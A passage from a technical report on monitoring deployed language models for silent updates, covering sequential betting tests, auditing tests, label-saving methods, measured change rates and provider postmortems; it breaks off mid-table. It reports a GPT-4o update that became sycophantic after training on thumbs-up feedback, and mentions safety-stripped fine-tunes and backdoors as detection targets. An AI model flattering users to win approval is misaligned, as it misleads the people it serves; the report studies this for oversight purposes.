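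If the refusal rate rises to 10 percent, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by 0.1 × log 2 + 0.9 × log 0.947, or about 0.0207 per prompt. A 20-fold gain therefore takes roughly log 20 / 0.0207 = 145 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 130 prompts across runs.

This calculation assumes that the betting starts when the change happens. If it starts 1,000 prompts earlier, the wealth will typically have shrunk to about one 18-millionth by the time of the update, and the alarm will take about 950 prompts instead of 145. Shin and colleagues avoid this by investing a new unit of wealth before every prompt. The total then follows a simple rule, known as the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure:

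$$M_n = (1 + M_{n-1})\,\frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_0(x_n)}$$

After $n$ prompts the observer has invested $n$ units, and if nothing has changed, the expected total is at most $n$. An alarm threshold of $1/\alpha$ therefore ensures that false alarms come at least $1/\alpha$ prompts apart on average. This guarantee is weaker than the one from Ville's inequality. A threshold of 20 would guarantee an average of only 20 prompts between false alarms, so practical thresholds are in the thousands. Methods that instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm often take longer to detect a change, as *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) points out.

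The same guarantee holds for a CUSUM chart that uses fair bets, even when the full distribution of the data is unknown. But this generality slows detection. For one false alarm a year in the refusal example, the guaranteed threshold is 10.5 instead of 6.2, which raises the average delay from 260 prompts to about 470.

### When the baseline is only an estimate

Observers rarely know the old refusal rate exactly. Suppose they estimated it at 5 percent after seeing 10 refusals in 200 prompts, but the true rate was 7 percent. The expected multiplier is then 0.07 × 2 + 0.93 × 0.947, or 1.02, so the bet favors the observer even though the model hasn't changed. The chance that the wealth will eventually reach 20 rises from at most 5 percent to about 70 percent.

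One solution is to bet against the highest baseline that is still plausible. Bets that are fair at 7 percent are unfavorable at any lower rate, so the false alarm limit holds again. But detecting a rise to 10 percent then takes about 490 prompts instead of 145. Collecting more baseline data before monitoring starts narrows the plausible range and reduces the number of prompts needed.

Another solution is to avoid fixing a baseline. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a method that can detect a change in an average from any value to any other. The method compares an interval computed forward from the start of the stream with one computed backward from the present, and signals a change when they no longer overlap.

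### The behavioral-shift auditing test

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied testing by betting to updated language models. Their test sends each prompt to both the old and the current version and scores both answers for one behavior, such as toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the wealth by

$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

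where $b$ is the old version's score and $b'$ is the current version's. The function $\phi$ is a small neural network trained on earlier prompts to find the difference between the two sets of scores. The test can therefore detect a change in the spread of the scores even if their average stays the same. The network never trains on a score before betting on it, which keeps the bet fair.

The tolerance $\epsilon$ sets how much change the observer will ignore. If the two versions differ by at most $\epsilon$, as measured by the best such network, the numerator averages at most $1+\epsilon$. That is never more than $e^{\epsilon}$, so the expected wealth still doesn't grow. This lets the test account for whether a change matters, but someone has to choose $\epsilon$ sensibly.

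The team set $\epsilon$ to zero and tested three open models against copies fine-tuned to remove their safety training. The test detected even the copies closest to the originals almost 80 percent of the time within 2,000 prompts. The false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent when the team compared each model with itself.

In the first study with a tolerance, the team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five groups of ordinary tasks and checked for a rise in toxicity. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.0038, the distance between Llama and the same model with different sampling settings. All five versions exceeded it in every test of 4,000 prompts. The version fine-tuned on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes was the most toxic, more so than a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

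In the second study, the tolerance was the change in translation quality produced by adding examples to the prompt. After 100 prompts, the test nearly always distinguished Llama from Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model. That was an easy case, because Aya's average score was 0.297 and Llama's was 0.168.

As with the two-sample tests, an outsider needs saved answers from the old version. The toxicity scores came from Perspective API, another hosted service, so the earlier warning about judges that change also applies.

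### Monitors that learn what to look for

Richter's test requires a scoring rule for each behavior, but nobody knows in advance what the next update will change. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor revise its guess as answers arrive. In one version, a language model reads the past data and proposes yes-or-no questions whose answers seem to have become more or less common. A simple classifier combines them into a score, and the monitor bets on how the next item will score. It uses the Shiryaev–Roberts rule with the multiplier

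$$1 + \lambda\left(f(x_n) - \bar{f}\right)$$

where $f$ is the current scoring rule, $\bar{f}$ is its average over a saved set of answers from before the monitoring began, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet.

The team tested this on restaurant reviews in which the share that mentioned ambiance jumped from 52 to 88 percent. The monitor soon proposed checking whether reviews mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. It detected the change sooner than monitors with a fixed rule, except for one that had been given the true direction of the change.

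The most relevant trial used an AI scribe, a program that drafts doctors' notes, at the University of California, San Francisco. The vendor had updated its model in February 2026 and disclosed only the date. The team built test streams from doctors' edits to notes from the 60 days before and after the update. The adaptive monitors again detected the change faster than the fixed ones. In one stream, the share of notes from which doctors removed unnecessary content fell from 91 to 68 percent, and many doctors said the drafts had improved.

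The false alarm guarantee is only approximate because $\bar{f}$ is an estimate. In simulations, 30 saved answers were enough to keep false alarms as rare as intended, but they probably wouldn't be enough for rare events. At a 5 percent refusal rate, 30 answers contain no refusals 21 percent of the time. In those cases, a monitor that bet directly on refusals would estimate the baseline as zero, and its wealth would grow with every refusal and never shrink.

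### Which answers should people label?

People have to check the answers to confirm some changes, such as a loss of accuracy. Their time is expensive, so several recent methods try to reach a decision with fewer labels.

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, runs the old and new versions on the same live traffic and collects labels only where they disagree. If both give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the case can't affect the difference in accuracy. So if the versions disagree on 1 percent of requests, accuracy can't have fallen by more than 1 point, and no labels are needed to know this. In replayed tests on 785 pairs of models, 56 percent of harmless updates passed without any labels. When labels were needed, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 for labeling a random sample.

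Most of those models were simple classifiers, and the guarantee doesn't cover free text that a judge has to grade. Balachandran counts a vendor's silent model swap as an update that needs checking, but a customer who finds out afterward may no longer be able to run the old version.

Zhou, Xie and Liu's *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) adds a judge model that predicts the outcome for every prompt before any person labels it. Their method, SOLD, determines whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance by running a separate betting test for each boundary until the evidence is conclusive. At most two of the tests can lead to a wrong decision, so each must reach a wealth of $2/\alpha$ instead of $1/\alpha$.

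SOLD labels prompts on which the judge is confident as well as those on which it is unsure. When a method rarely labels a prompt, it must give that label a large weight to keep the estimate unbiased. If the judge is confident but wrong, one such label can lose most of the wealth. The observer has to keep every bet small to guard against this, even if it never happens. SOLD therefore labels prompts more often when a mistake by the judge would do more damage.

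The team tested SOLD on past updates of open models, using questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Labeling the uncertain prompts took 9.5 times as many labels as SOLD, and Balachandran's method took 6.7 times as many. Random sampling took 5.4 times as many without the judge but 1.4 times as many with it, so most of the saving came from using the judge's predictions. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also found that random sampling sometimes beat more elaborate ways of choosing questions.

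### When the users change instead of the model

A provider, or a business with its own chatbot, can apply these methods to its usage logs, which record how often the model refuses, how long its answers are, how often users regenerate an answer and how often they click thumbs-down. These streams are large and cost nothing extra to collect, but they depend on the users as well as the model. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists changes in prompts, users, search results and tools among the things that can shift a monitored score.

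Suppose a model refuses 2 percent of programming questions and 20 percent of medical ones. If 10 percent of questions are medical, the overall refusal rate is 3.8 percent. If a health scare raises the medical share to 30 percent, the overall rate nearly doubles to 7.4 percent, although the model treats every question as before.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose an update raises the refusal rate for medical questions from 20 to 30 percent while their share falls from 10 to 4 percent. The overall rate falls from 3.8 to 3.1 percent, which hides the change. Stratification, which means tracking each kind of question separately, makes it possible to split the total:

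$$r_2 - r_1 = \sum_k w_{k,1}\,(r_{k,2} - r_{k,1}) \;+\; \sum_k (w_{k,2} - w_{k,1})\,r_{k,2}$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of questions of type $k$, $r_k$ is their refusal rate, and 1 and 2 mark the periods before and after. The first sum, +1.0 points in this example, is the effect of the changed refusal rates with the old mix of questions. The second, −1.7 points, is the effect of the new mix.

Stratification works only if the questions within each type stay similar. Medical questions might become riskier without becoming more common. Users' standards can also change. In the scribe trial, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may edit less because they have come to trust the drafts, which would look like an improvement in the model.

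When a fixed set of prompts is replayed, changes in the users can't affect the results. If refusals rise in the usage data but not on the replayed prompts, the users have probably changed. But an update may instead have affected a kind of request that the set doesn't cover, or a part of the product that the replayed prompts bypass. Replayed prompts also can't show whether people click thumbs-down more often.

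The most reliable method is a concurrent control group. The provider randomly assigns some users to the old version and others to the new one over the same period, so an outside event such as a health scare affects both groups equally. Software companies call this a canary test when they use it to catch faults early in a new release. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes canary tests at Netflix that compare the whole distribution of a measurement. These tests can stop a release at any time without raising the false alarm rate. An outsider can't assign users, but can send the same prompts to an old snapshot and the current alias on the same day, while the provider still offers both.

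### Weekends, gradual rollouts and small groups

Regular cycles can also look like drift. Suppose the refusal rate is always 3 percent on weekdays and 10 percent on weekends, which averages 5 percent over the week. With 100 prompts a day, the CUSUM chart described earlier would gain about 4 points on an average weekend, enough to pass the one-month threshold. On a busy service with thousands of prompts a day, the chart would pass any of the thresholds. Comparing each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks helps, but doesn't account for holidays or exam seasons.

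A control group also solves this problem. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) models events such as errors in each group as arriving at a rate that varies over time. If 5 percent of traffic is randomly assigned to the new version and the versions are equally good, about 5 percent of thumbs-down clicks should come from the new version, whether the hour is busy or quiet. If the new version doubles the rate of these clicks, its share rises to 9.5 percent. This is almost the same bet as in the refusal example, and the wealth would reach 20 after about 170 clicks from both versions combined. When the provider moves more traffic to the new version, the observer only has to adjust the odds. One annoyed user may click many times, so it is safer to count each user once.

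Gradual rollouts are much harder to detect from outside. Suppose the old version refuses 5 percent of the test prompts, the new version refuses 10 percent, and the new version handles a tenth of all requests. The observed refusal rate rises only to 5.5 percent, and detecting that takes about 11,700 prompts, compared with 145 if the new version handled every request. The estimated date of the change may therefore be when the rollout became large enough to notice, not when it began. If the provider assigns whole accounts to a version, an observer with one account sees either the full change or none of it, so spreading the prompts over several accounts helps.

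When a change affects only a small group of requests, the same dilution is permanent. If refusals double from 5 to 10 percent in 1 percent of traffic, the overall rate rises to 5.05 percent, and a monitor of all traffic would need about 1.1 million requests to detect the change. If the observer instead divides the traffic into 100 equal groups and monitors each one separately, the wealth in a group must reach 2,000 instead of 20 to keep the total false alarm rate at 5 percent. That takes about 370 requests from the affected group, or 37,000 in total. In the experiments for *Who Drifted*, a pooled monitor never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, even when the expensive judge scored 30 percent of the answers. A monitor that tracked each topic separately could detect it with the same amount of judging.

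This works only if someone has divided the traffic in a way that isolates the affected requests. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor, which alters a model's behavior only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger.

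## How often do models change under an unchanged name?

Only providers have complete records of their updates, so outsiders have to estimate the rate from monitoring. In the largest such monitoring record, from 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent their one-letter logprob test every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers. Over more than four months, they collected 1.7 million responses and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints. They watched some endpoints for only part of that period. Monitoring time across all endpoints totaled 42.8 years, so the average rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If every endpoint changed independently at that rate, a customer who used one for a year would have a 58 percent chance of at least one change.

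### What counted as a change

The count of 37 depends heavily on the rule for raising an alarm. Each hour, the team compared the last 24 responses with the 24 before them, using the average shift in logprobs described earlier. They reported a change only if this shift exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

A shift of 1.0 is very large, meaning that the probability of a typical token rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The shift in the earlier worked example was only 0.08. The rule therefore misses most of the small updates that the same test can detect in the laboratory. It also tends to miss short faults, because a six-hour problem affects only a quarter of the 24 responses.

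The team set the thresholds so high because it had no ground truth, meaning no list of real changes to check the alarms against. Without such a list, nobody can calculate the false alarm rate or the power on live endpoints. In June and July 2025, the team asked some providers about the suspected changes it had found by then. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

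Some of the alarms look more serious than others. On a Crusoe endpoint, a different token became the most likely response to "x". On a Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which the team attributes to a superficial change in the tokenizer. Two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there may have been fewer than 37 separate events.

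The B3IT test, which detects broken ties between first tokens, gave a higher rate. Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days around January 2026 and found changes on eight. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, though with so few events, anything from 1.0 to 4.7 is plausible. They counted a change only if the average distance from the reference answers stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Chance is very unlikely to produce four days in a row above 0.5 on an endpoint with five border inputs, but new hardware or a lasting shift in traffic could.

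The higher rate doesn't show that providers made more changes in 2026. The two studies covered different endpoints, and a tie can break after a much smaller update than the logprob rule needed to detect a change.

One of the eight changes has a public explanation. On January 29, Together AI noted in its changelog that it was redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two more changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had redirected requests for that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, and the team suggests that the other two hosts may have made a similar swap. Together published the confirmed change, so it was not strictly silent, but a customer who read only the model's answers would not have known about it.

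### Biases measured again under the same name

Facchini ran the same investment experiment in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026 to look for changes in the models' behavior. Each model read a pitch for an AI language-learning tool and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, pronouns and university. Of the four models tested in 2025, only `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` was still available under its old name through the same service a year later.

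That snapshot offered more money to founders from elite universities, such as Harvard, than to those from less prestigious ones, such as the University of Utah. The gap fell from 0.47 standard deviations (about €17,000) in 2025 to 0.37 (about €13,000) in 2026, and was 0.38 five weeks later. The prompts were identical to the byte, so a change of wording can't explain the drop.

The evidence that the model's overall pattern of preferences changed is stronger than the evidence that this particular bias shrank. Facchini measured nine effects, including those of gender and the founder's apparent origin, and a joint test of all nine gave a p-value of 0.005. But when Facchini treated the 36 founder names, rather than the 5,400 requests in each run, as the independent observations, no single effect was significant after correction for multiple tests. In that analysis, the drop in the elite premium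 had a p-value of 0.08 even before the correction.

Facchini's software did not save the model name that the server returned in 2025, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. The code is therefore the only evidence of which model answered that year.

In the five-week repeats, GPT-4.1, a DeepSeek model and a Mistral model showed no reliable change. Claude Fable 5.1's premium for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, and the gap in euros nearly doubled from about €37,000. This change passed the strict correction. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved, from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run. Facchini reasonably treats this as instability rather than drift. A study with only one short run on each date could easily have reported it as an update.

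### One habit halved and another stayed the same

Huang found a more selective change in Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose name Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. The study compared answers from June and August 2026 to matched questions about moral dilemmas, sent through the same command-line program. Two of its measures run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no bias. One measures how strongly the order of the printed options affects the answer, and the other measures the effect of asking whether the model "approves" or "opposes".

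With reasoning off, the order effect shrank from −0.176 to −0.091 in seven weeks, while the verb effect stayed at −0.273. Averaging the two effects would have made the change look much smaller. The first figure comes from only 11 matched groups of questions, so its exact size is uncertain, but two larger comparisons showed drops of 41 to 48 percent.

Two other changes were easier to see. At the low effort setting, the model reasoned before 59 percent of its answers in June and before none in August. It also began to refuse to answer two dilemmas about veterinary medicine. The loss of reasoning at low effort can't explain the smaller order effect, because Huang measured that effect with reasoning off on both dates.

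For comparison, Huang sent two other Claude models identical prompts two to four weeks apart, and 97.5 and 98.8 percent of the answers matched. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 85.6 percent of the time after 3 to 14 days. A level of disagreement that is acceptable for one model could therefore be a warning sign for another.

Anthropic may still have kept its promise of constant weights, since the promise allows for "minor differences" caused by the systems around them. But losing all reasoning at one effort setting is hard to call minor for a customer who relied on it. Huang found no notice of these changes and could not identify their cause.

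### Chatbots checked every day

The systems behind chat apps may change more often than API endpoints do. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) tested four models, one of them at two effort settings, through their ordinary chat interfaces. Twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026, each chatbot scored 40 actions by US presidents from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial), and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5.

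Two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points per presidential action. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list each day. Over longer gaps, differences grew slowly, except across three changes that Vasilyev identified in the service itself.

The clearest change was at Mistral. On September 27, the account moved to a new version of the interface, which looked to the user mostly like a renamed option. The average absolute score for presidential actions fell from 3.2 to 2.5. Confidence fell from 4.1 to 2.9 on a five-point scale, and the comments on presidential actions became almost three times as long. Every day after the switch had lower confidence and longer comments than any day before it. Mistral's release notes mention the migration, but its documentation does not name the model behind the new version.

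Claude Sonnet 5 appears to have switched back and forth. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, it usually answered January 2026, but on six days it answered August 2026. A model's statements about itself are poor evidence alone, but on those six days its comments were also 16 percent longer and it rated the reforms as less beneficial and less contested. On one day in the middle of this period, it again answered January, and its comments and ratings returned to normal. The best explanation is that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

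The third change affected Claude Opus 5, which gave many more neutral scores on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. At the highest effort setting, 14.3 percent of its scores for presidential actions on those days were zero, compared with 2.5 percent on the other days before the release and 0.2 percent afterward. Anthropic's published system prompt hadn't changed, and Opus 5 gave the same knowledge cutoff throughout.

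Vasilyev found those five days by looking through the data, which makes a direct test of them unreliable, so he compared all days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all days from then on. Eleven of the 12 measures differed at the 5 percent level, but the measures are related, so these are not 11 separate confirmations.

Three changes among four models in 30 days would be about nine per model per year, but one month is too short for a reliable rate. The month may also have been unusual, since it included a product migration at Mistral and a major release at Anthropic. Longer studies of chatbots' political answers also found changes. Vasilyev, Cen and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models nearly every day in the months around the 2024 US election. Some answers shifted slowly, while others jumped from one day to the next. Known updates could explain some of the jumps but not all. Nogueira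 and colleagues (2026) ran weekly queries for 36 weeks and found a small shift to the right in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, often around new releases.

### Did OpenAI alter a dated GPT-4o snapshot?

One claim of a silent update has much weaker support. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) used the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` as a judge. Another model answered questions using 11 strategies, such as working step by step or using analogies. GPT-4o compared each answer with a standard one, and the program raised a strategy's weight after a win and lowered it after a loss.

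Liu wanted to know whether preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another. The measure was

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert w_{A\to B} - w_B\rVert}{\lVert w_B\rVert}$$

where $w_B$ is the list of strategy weights after training on task type B alone, and $w_{A\to B}$ is the list after training on A first and then on B. In May 2026, eight runs that went from text tasks to visual ones gave an average of 1.18, with a range of 0.74 to 1.74. In June, eight more runs all gave zero. The paper concludes that "the only plausible explanation is a silent model update."

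The two batches clearly differ, but at least three other explanations are plausible. Liu reached GPT-4o through a third-party proxy, api2d, which could have changed its own settings or sent the requests to another model. Liu reports verifying the endpoint's identity, but a matching name doesn't show which model answered. The earlier study of shadow APIs found several that failed a fingerprint check for the model they advertised.

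A software fault or failed requests would explain the zeros better than a new version of GPT-4o would. The program draws strategies at random and adjusts a weight after every verdict, so even a judge that answered at random would leave uneven weights, as Liu's test with a random judge confirms. For $\gamma$ to be zero, two separately trained lists have to match, which would happen if the verdicts never reached the program and the weights stayed where they started. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu excludes a GPT-4o result with zero accuracy and perfectly even weights as a "data artifact", and the June zeros may be one too.

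Other judges also produced many zeros, including 29 of 30 runs in which DeepSeek judged its own answers. Liu suggests that DeepSeek may have been too weak a judge to tell the answers apart. A shared fault in the program could also explain the zeros, and could have affected all eight June runs with GPT-4o at once. The small p-value for the difference between May and June is therefore no more evidence of an update than of a fault.

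The effect returned on June 27, when Liu tested the same snapshot name through a different service, DMXAPI, and found average values of 0.99 and 1.17 for the two directions. Ten further runs that day also produced no zeros. If OpenAI altered the snapshot, it must have either undone the change within weeks or served the altered version to only some customers. Both are possible, but a temporary fault at the proxy or in Liu's program requires fewer assumptions. The paper lists a test of OpenAI's official API as completed through DMXAPI in one section, but says in another that nobody attempted one.

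Chauvin and colleagues found no change in this snapshot on OpenAI's own endpoint, but their logprob record covers only June to December 2025, months before Liu's first batch, so it can't settle the matter. They did detect a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure over the same period, so evidence about a model on one service may not apply to another. The raw responses from Liu's June runs would be more useful, because they would show whether GPT-4o had returned verdicts at all.

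### Rates by type of provider

Of the studies here, only the logprob study covers enough endpoints to compare types of provider. The table combines that study's counts but leaves out DeepSeek's single endpoint, which the team monitored for only about a month. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

| Who served the model | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year |
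|---|---|---|---|
| Six companies that host open models | 31.4 | 34 | 1.1 (0.8 to 1.5) |
| Azure | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 (0.2 to 4.5) |
| xAI | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 (0.0 to 2.0) |
| OpenAI | 6.9 | 0 | 0 (0 to 0.5) |

The rate of suspected changes varied widely among hosts of open models. Fireworks had 2.2 per endpoint-year, Chutes had 0.8 and Hyperbolic had none. The ranges in the table assume that changes are independent. They are probably too narrow, because a single software upgrade can affect many of a host's endpoints at once.

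Open models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, although Chauvin and colleagues point out that users might expect them to be more stable because anyone can keep a copy of the weights. A host could keep serving the published weights, but it still chooses the compression, software and hardware, and can even substitute another model.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain why the study detected no changes at OpenAI. If OpenAI's 19 endpoints had changed at the study's average rate, the chance of detecting none would have been about 1 in 400. But the study's high threshold probably missed some smaller changes. Facchini cites OpenAI's statement that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and can alter the output of the same model, so there should have been a dozen or more such changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. The result also covers only API endpoints that returned logprobs in 2025,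 so it is weak evidence about the ChatGPT app or newer models that don't return them.

None of these rates measures how often models get worse. A suspected change may be a new tokenizer, a different chip or a better model. When Together redirected requests from a 7-billion-parameter model to a newer one twice its size, many customers may have received better answers, while others' tuned prompts may have stopped working. Mistral's new chat system gave more consistent scores, but someone comparing scores from before and after September 27 would have been misled.

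Harmful changes can also go uncounted. For example, a test that sends only the letter "x" might have missed Claude Sonnet 4.6's new refusals of veterinary questions. Neither monitoring study measured accuracy, refusals or any other quality before and after its alarms. Estimating how often updates do harm would require answers to a broad set of prompts from many endpoints, saved before the updates.

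## Why do offline evaluations and A/B tests miss behavioral regressions?

Providers can compare a new version with the old one before releasing it to everyone. An offline evaluation runs the new version on prepared prompts. An A/B test then gives it to randomly chosen users and compares their behavior with that of users on the old version. But in three cases between April 2025 and April 2026, users complained about problems that internal checks had missed or underestimated. The companies have an interest in playing down their mistakes, but their later explanations are unusually specific.

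### The flattering GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

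The offline evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk with each new model, and some said this one felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

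The rollout finished on April 25, and by Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The problem may be older than the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT.

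### Three bugs at Anthropic

In the second case, nobody meant to change the model's behavior. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude.

The first began on August 5, 2025, when the router started sending about 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming million-token context window (the amount of text the model can take into account). On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers made this misrouting much more common. It peaked on August 31, when 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers in a single hour.

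The second fault began on August 25 on servers with Google's TPU chips. A wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters.

The third came from new code for choosing tokens, deployed at about the same time. The servers used a faster, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and a compiler bug sometimes made it drop the most probable one of all. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this until August, when engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug was hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running.

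Anthropic usually checked for problems with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and releases to small canary groups. The evaluations missed the degradation partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI. A benchmark that scores only the final answer counts a recovered mistake as a success, even though a user would see the mistake and have to wait for the fix.

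The first complaints, in early August, were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic started investigating only late that month. An early public notice, which Willison linked to on August 30, covered only 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic corrected the TPU setting on September 2, after eight days, and the routing on September 4, after 30 days. The routing fix did not reach every platform until September 18. Anthropic removed the faulty token selection from Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and from Opus 3 on September 12. In its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users whose detailed reports had helped identify and isolate the bugs.

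### Three changes to Claude Code

The third case is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints in 2026 to three separate changes.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the program, so this update was not silent. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 Anthropic restored high effort. The evaluations had detected the loss, but Anthropic underestimated how much users would mind it.

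On March 26, Anthropic released a change to how Claude Code handles sessions left idle for more than an hour. When the user returned, the program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, it deleted earlier reasoning at every later turn too. The model continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check one piece of a program at a time), end-to-end tests and daily use by staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

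On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

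The API was unaffected throughout, so none of the endpoint tests described earlier could have caught these changes.

### Tests that missed flattery or rewarded it

The offline evaluations of GPT-4o missed sycophancy because none of them tested for it, just as nobody was measuring how often models mentioned goblins. An A/B test can detect behavior that nobody thought to test for, since users can react to anything. But OpenAI's test measured things such as thumbs-up clicks and preferences between answers, and people often like to be flattered. A larger test would have measured that preference more precisely without showing that the flattery was a problem.

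OpenAI had also just added thumbs-up clicks, the same kind of feedback the A/B test counted, to the model's training. A model trained to earn those clicks will probably do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better. The A/B test was therefore much weaker evidence than it would have been for an update trained without them.

The combination of changes only partly explains why testing missed the regression. It explains why each change passed its own test, since ten changes have 1,023 possible combinations, too many to test. But OpenAI also evaluates the combined model before launch, and that evaluation failed because it didn't measure sycophancy. The word limit in Claude Code also did its damage in combination with other prompt changes, and the remedy there was to test the complete prompt on more tasks and then remove lines.

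In hindsight, OpenAI concluded that it should have paid closer attention to its expert testers. The company did not say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, and how much a doubt reveals depends on that rate. Suppose 1 update in 20 is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of the bad ones and 40 percent of the good ones. Their unease then raises the chance that an update is bad from 5 to about 10 percent. That increase alone would hardly justify canceling a launch, but it would justify spending a few days finding out what the testers had noticed. In this case, the test described earlier, with pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's stated opinion, might have been enough.

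### Tests of a different system

Anthropic's staff used a version of Claude Code built for testing new features, not the public one. An internal experiment with message queuing made the idle-session bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested public builds. Using the public version would therefore have helped, but might not have exposed the bug.

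The tests also have to use the model the way users do. An automated coding test normally runs without a break, so repeating it won't trigger a fault that requires a session to sit idle for an hour.

An evaluation sent directly to a correctly configured server can't encounter the routing error. An A/B test of two model versions also can't detect the error if it affects both groups equally. If the router sends 0.8 percent of each group's requests to the wrong servers, the effect cancels out of the comparison, however many people take part. To detect it with an A/B test, the provider would have to randomize the infrastructure change itself, for example by leaving half of the traffic on the old router.

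### How a small fault disappears in an average

Suppose a provider does exactly that. Anthropic has not published failure rates, so assume that requests normally fail 5 percent of the time and that misrouted ones fail 25 percent of the time. If the new router misdirects 0.8 percent of requests, the overall failure rate becomes

$$0.992 \times 5\% + 0.008 \times 25\% = 5.16\%$$

The increase is only 0.16 percentage points. With the sample-size formula used earlier for refusals, at 80 percent power and a 5 percent false alarm rate, each group in the A/B test needs

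$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.0516 \times 0.9484)}{0.0016^2} \approx 295{,}000$$

requests. The table repeats the calculation for other shares, including the peak on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude:

| Share of requests affected | Overall failure rate | Requests needed per group |
|---|---|---|
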